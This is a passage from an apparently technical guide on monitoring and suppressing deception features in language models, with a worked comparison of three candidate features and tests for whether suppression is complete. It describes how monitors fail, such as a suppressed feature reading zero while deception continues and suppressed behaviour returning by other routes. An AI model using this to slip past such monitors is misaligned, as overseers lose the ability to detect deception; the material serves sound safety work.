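The choice of features affected the result. On the same 48 prompts and at the same strength, features chosen by SAeUron's method brought the cat back 21 times, compared with 8 times for features chosen by the audit's own method. If one set of features doesn't bring the concept back, another set still might.

### Testing completeness

A suppressed feature is a poor instrument for checking its own suppression. If the operator sets a deception feature to zero, it will read zero afterwards even if the model is still deceiving. Testing completeness requires evidence from elsewhere:

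- **Behaviour on new kinds of prompt.** Other languages, longer conversations and other forms of deception may use features that the first search missed.
- **A new probe on later layers.** The operator keeps the feature suppressed and trains a linear probe on the edited model's activations. If the probe can still detect deception, another copy of the information may exist, although the model may not use it.
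- **A second attribution search.** The operator looks for features that contribute to the deceptive replies that remain. In the worked example, there were 28. If removing a second group lowers the number to 8, the first group was incomplete.

A study from June 2026 found that suppressed behaviour could usually be recovered even while the chosen features stayed suppressed. An operator should therefore expect suppression to be incomplete unless a determined search has failed to find another route to the behaviour. Such a search can't rule one out, so the operator should also keep a separate check on the model's output. Fine-tuning may create new routes, which is a reason to repeat the tests after every update.

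### Three features compared

Suppose the operator has three candidate features for deception. As before, a monitor must catch at least half of the 100 deceptive replies among 100,000 a day, with about 100 false alarms. For suppression, the unedited model deceives on 40% of the test prompts, and removing matched random features lowers the rate to 39%.

| Feature | AUC | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | Deception after removal | Largest loss on an unrelated test |
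|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 70% | 39% | 0.1 points |
| B | 0.72 | 0% | 7% | 0.6 points |
| C | 0.95 | 62% | 6% | 0.4 points |

If A and C also pass the other monitoring tests, and B and C pass the tests of broken replies and completeness, the decisions are:

| Feature | Use it for monitoring? | Use it for suppression? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes. It catches 70 deceptive replies a day with about 100 false alarms. | No. Removing it has no more effect than removing random features. |
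| B | No. It can't catch deceptive replies without flagging about half of the honest ones. | Yes. Removing it brings deception below the limit at a small cost. |
| C | Yes. It catches 62 deceptive replies a day with about 100 false alarms. | Yes. It has a large effect and a small cost. |

Feature A might still belong to a group worth suppressing, so the operator should ablate it together with features that carry the same information before rejecting it.

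Suppose feature B represents persuasive writing, which most deceptive replies depend on but many honest replies also use. It is active on 95% of deceptive replies and 51% of honest ones, always at the same value. Its AUC is 0.72, and an alarm based on it would flag about 51,000 honest replies a day. Suppressing the feature would change those replies too, so the operator should check honest persuasive writing especially closely. Partial suppression wouldn't help much, because the feature, when active, has the same value in both groups.

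An AUC of 0.72 could also come from a feature that is active on 50% of deceptive replies and 6% of honest ones. Zeroing it couldn't change the other half of the deceptive replies, where it is inactive, so the deception rate would stay at 20% or more and the feature would fail.

Feature C passes for both monitoring and suppression, but it may not work for both at once. If the monitor reads the feature after suppression has set it to zero, the alarm will never go off. If it reads the feature beforehand, many alarms will be for replies that suppression then makes honest. The replies that are still deceptive will probably be those in which the feature was weak or inactive, and the alarm is most likely to miss those. An operator who suppresses C should therefore monitor with a different signal and measure that monitor's recall while suppression is running.
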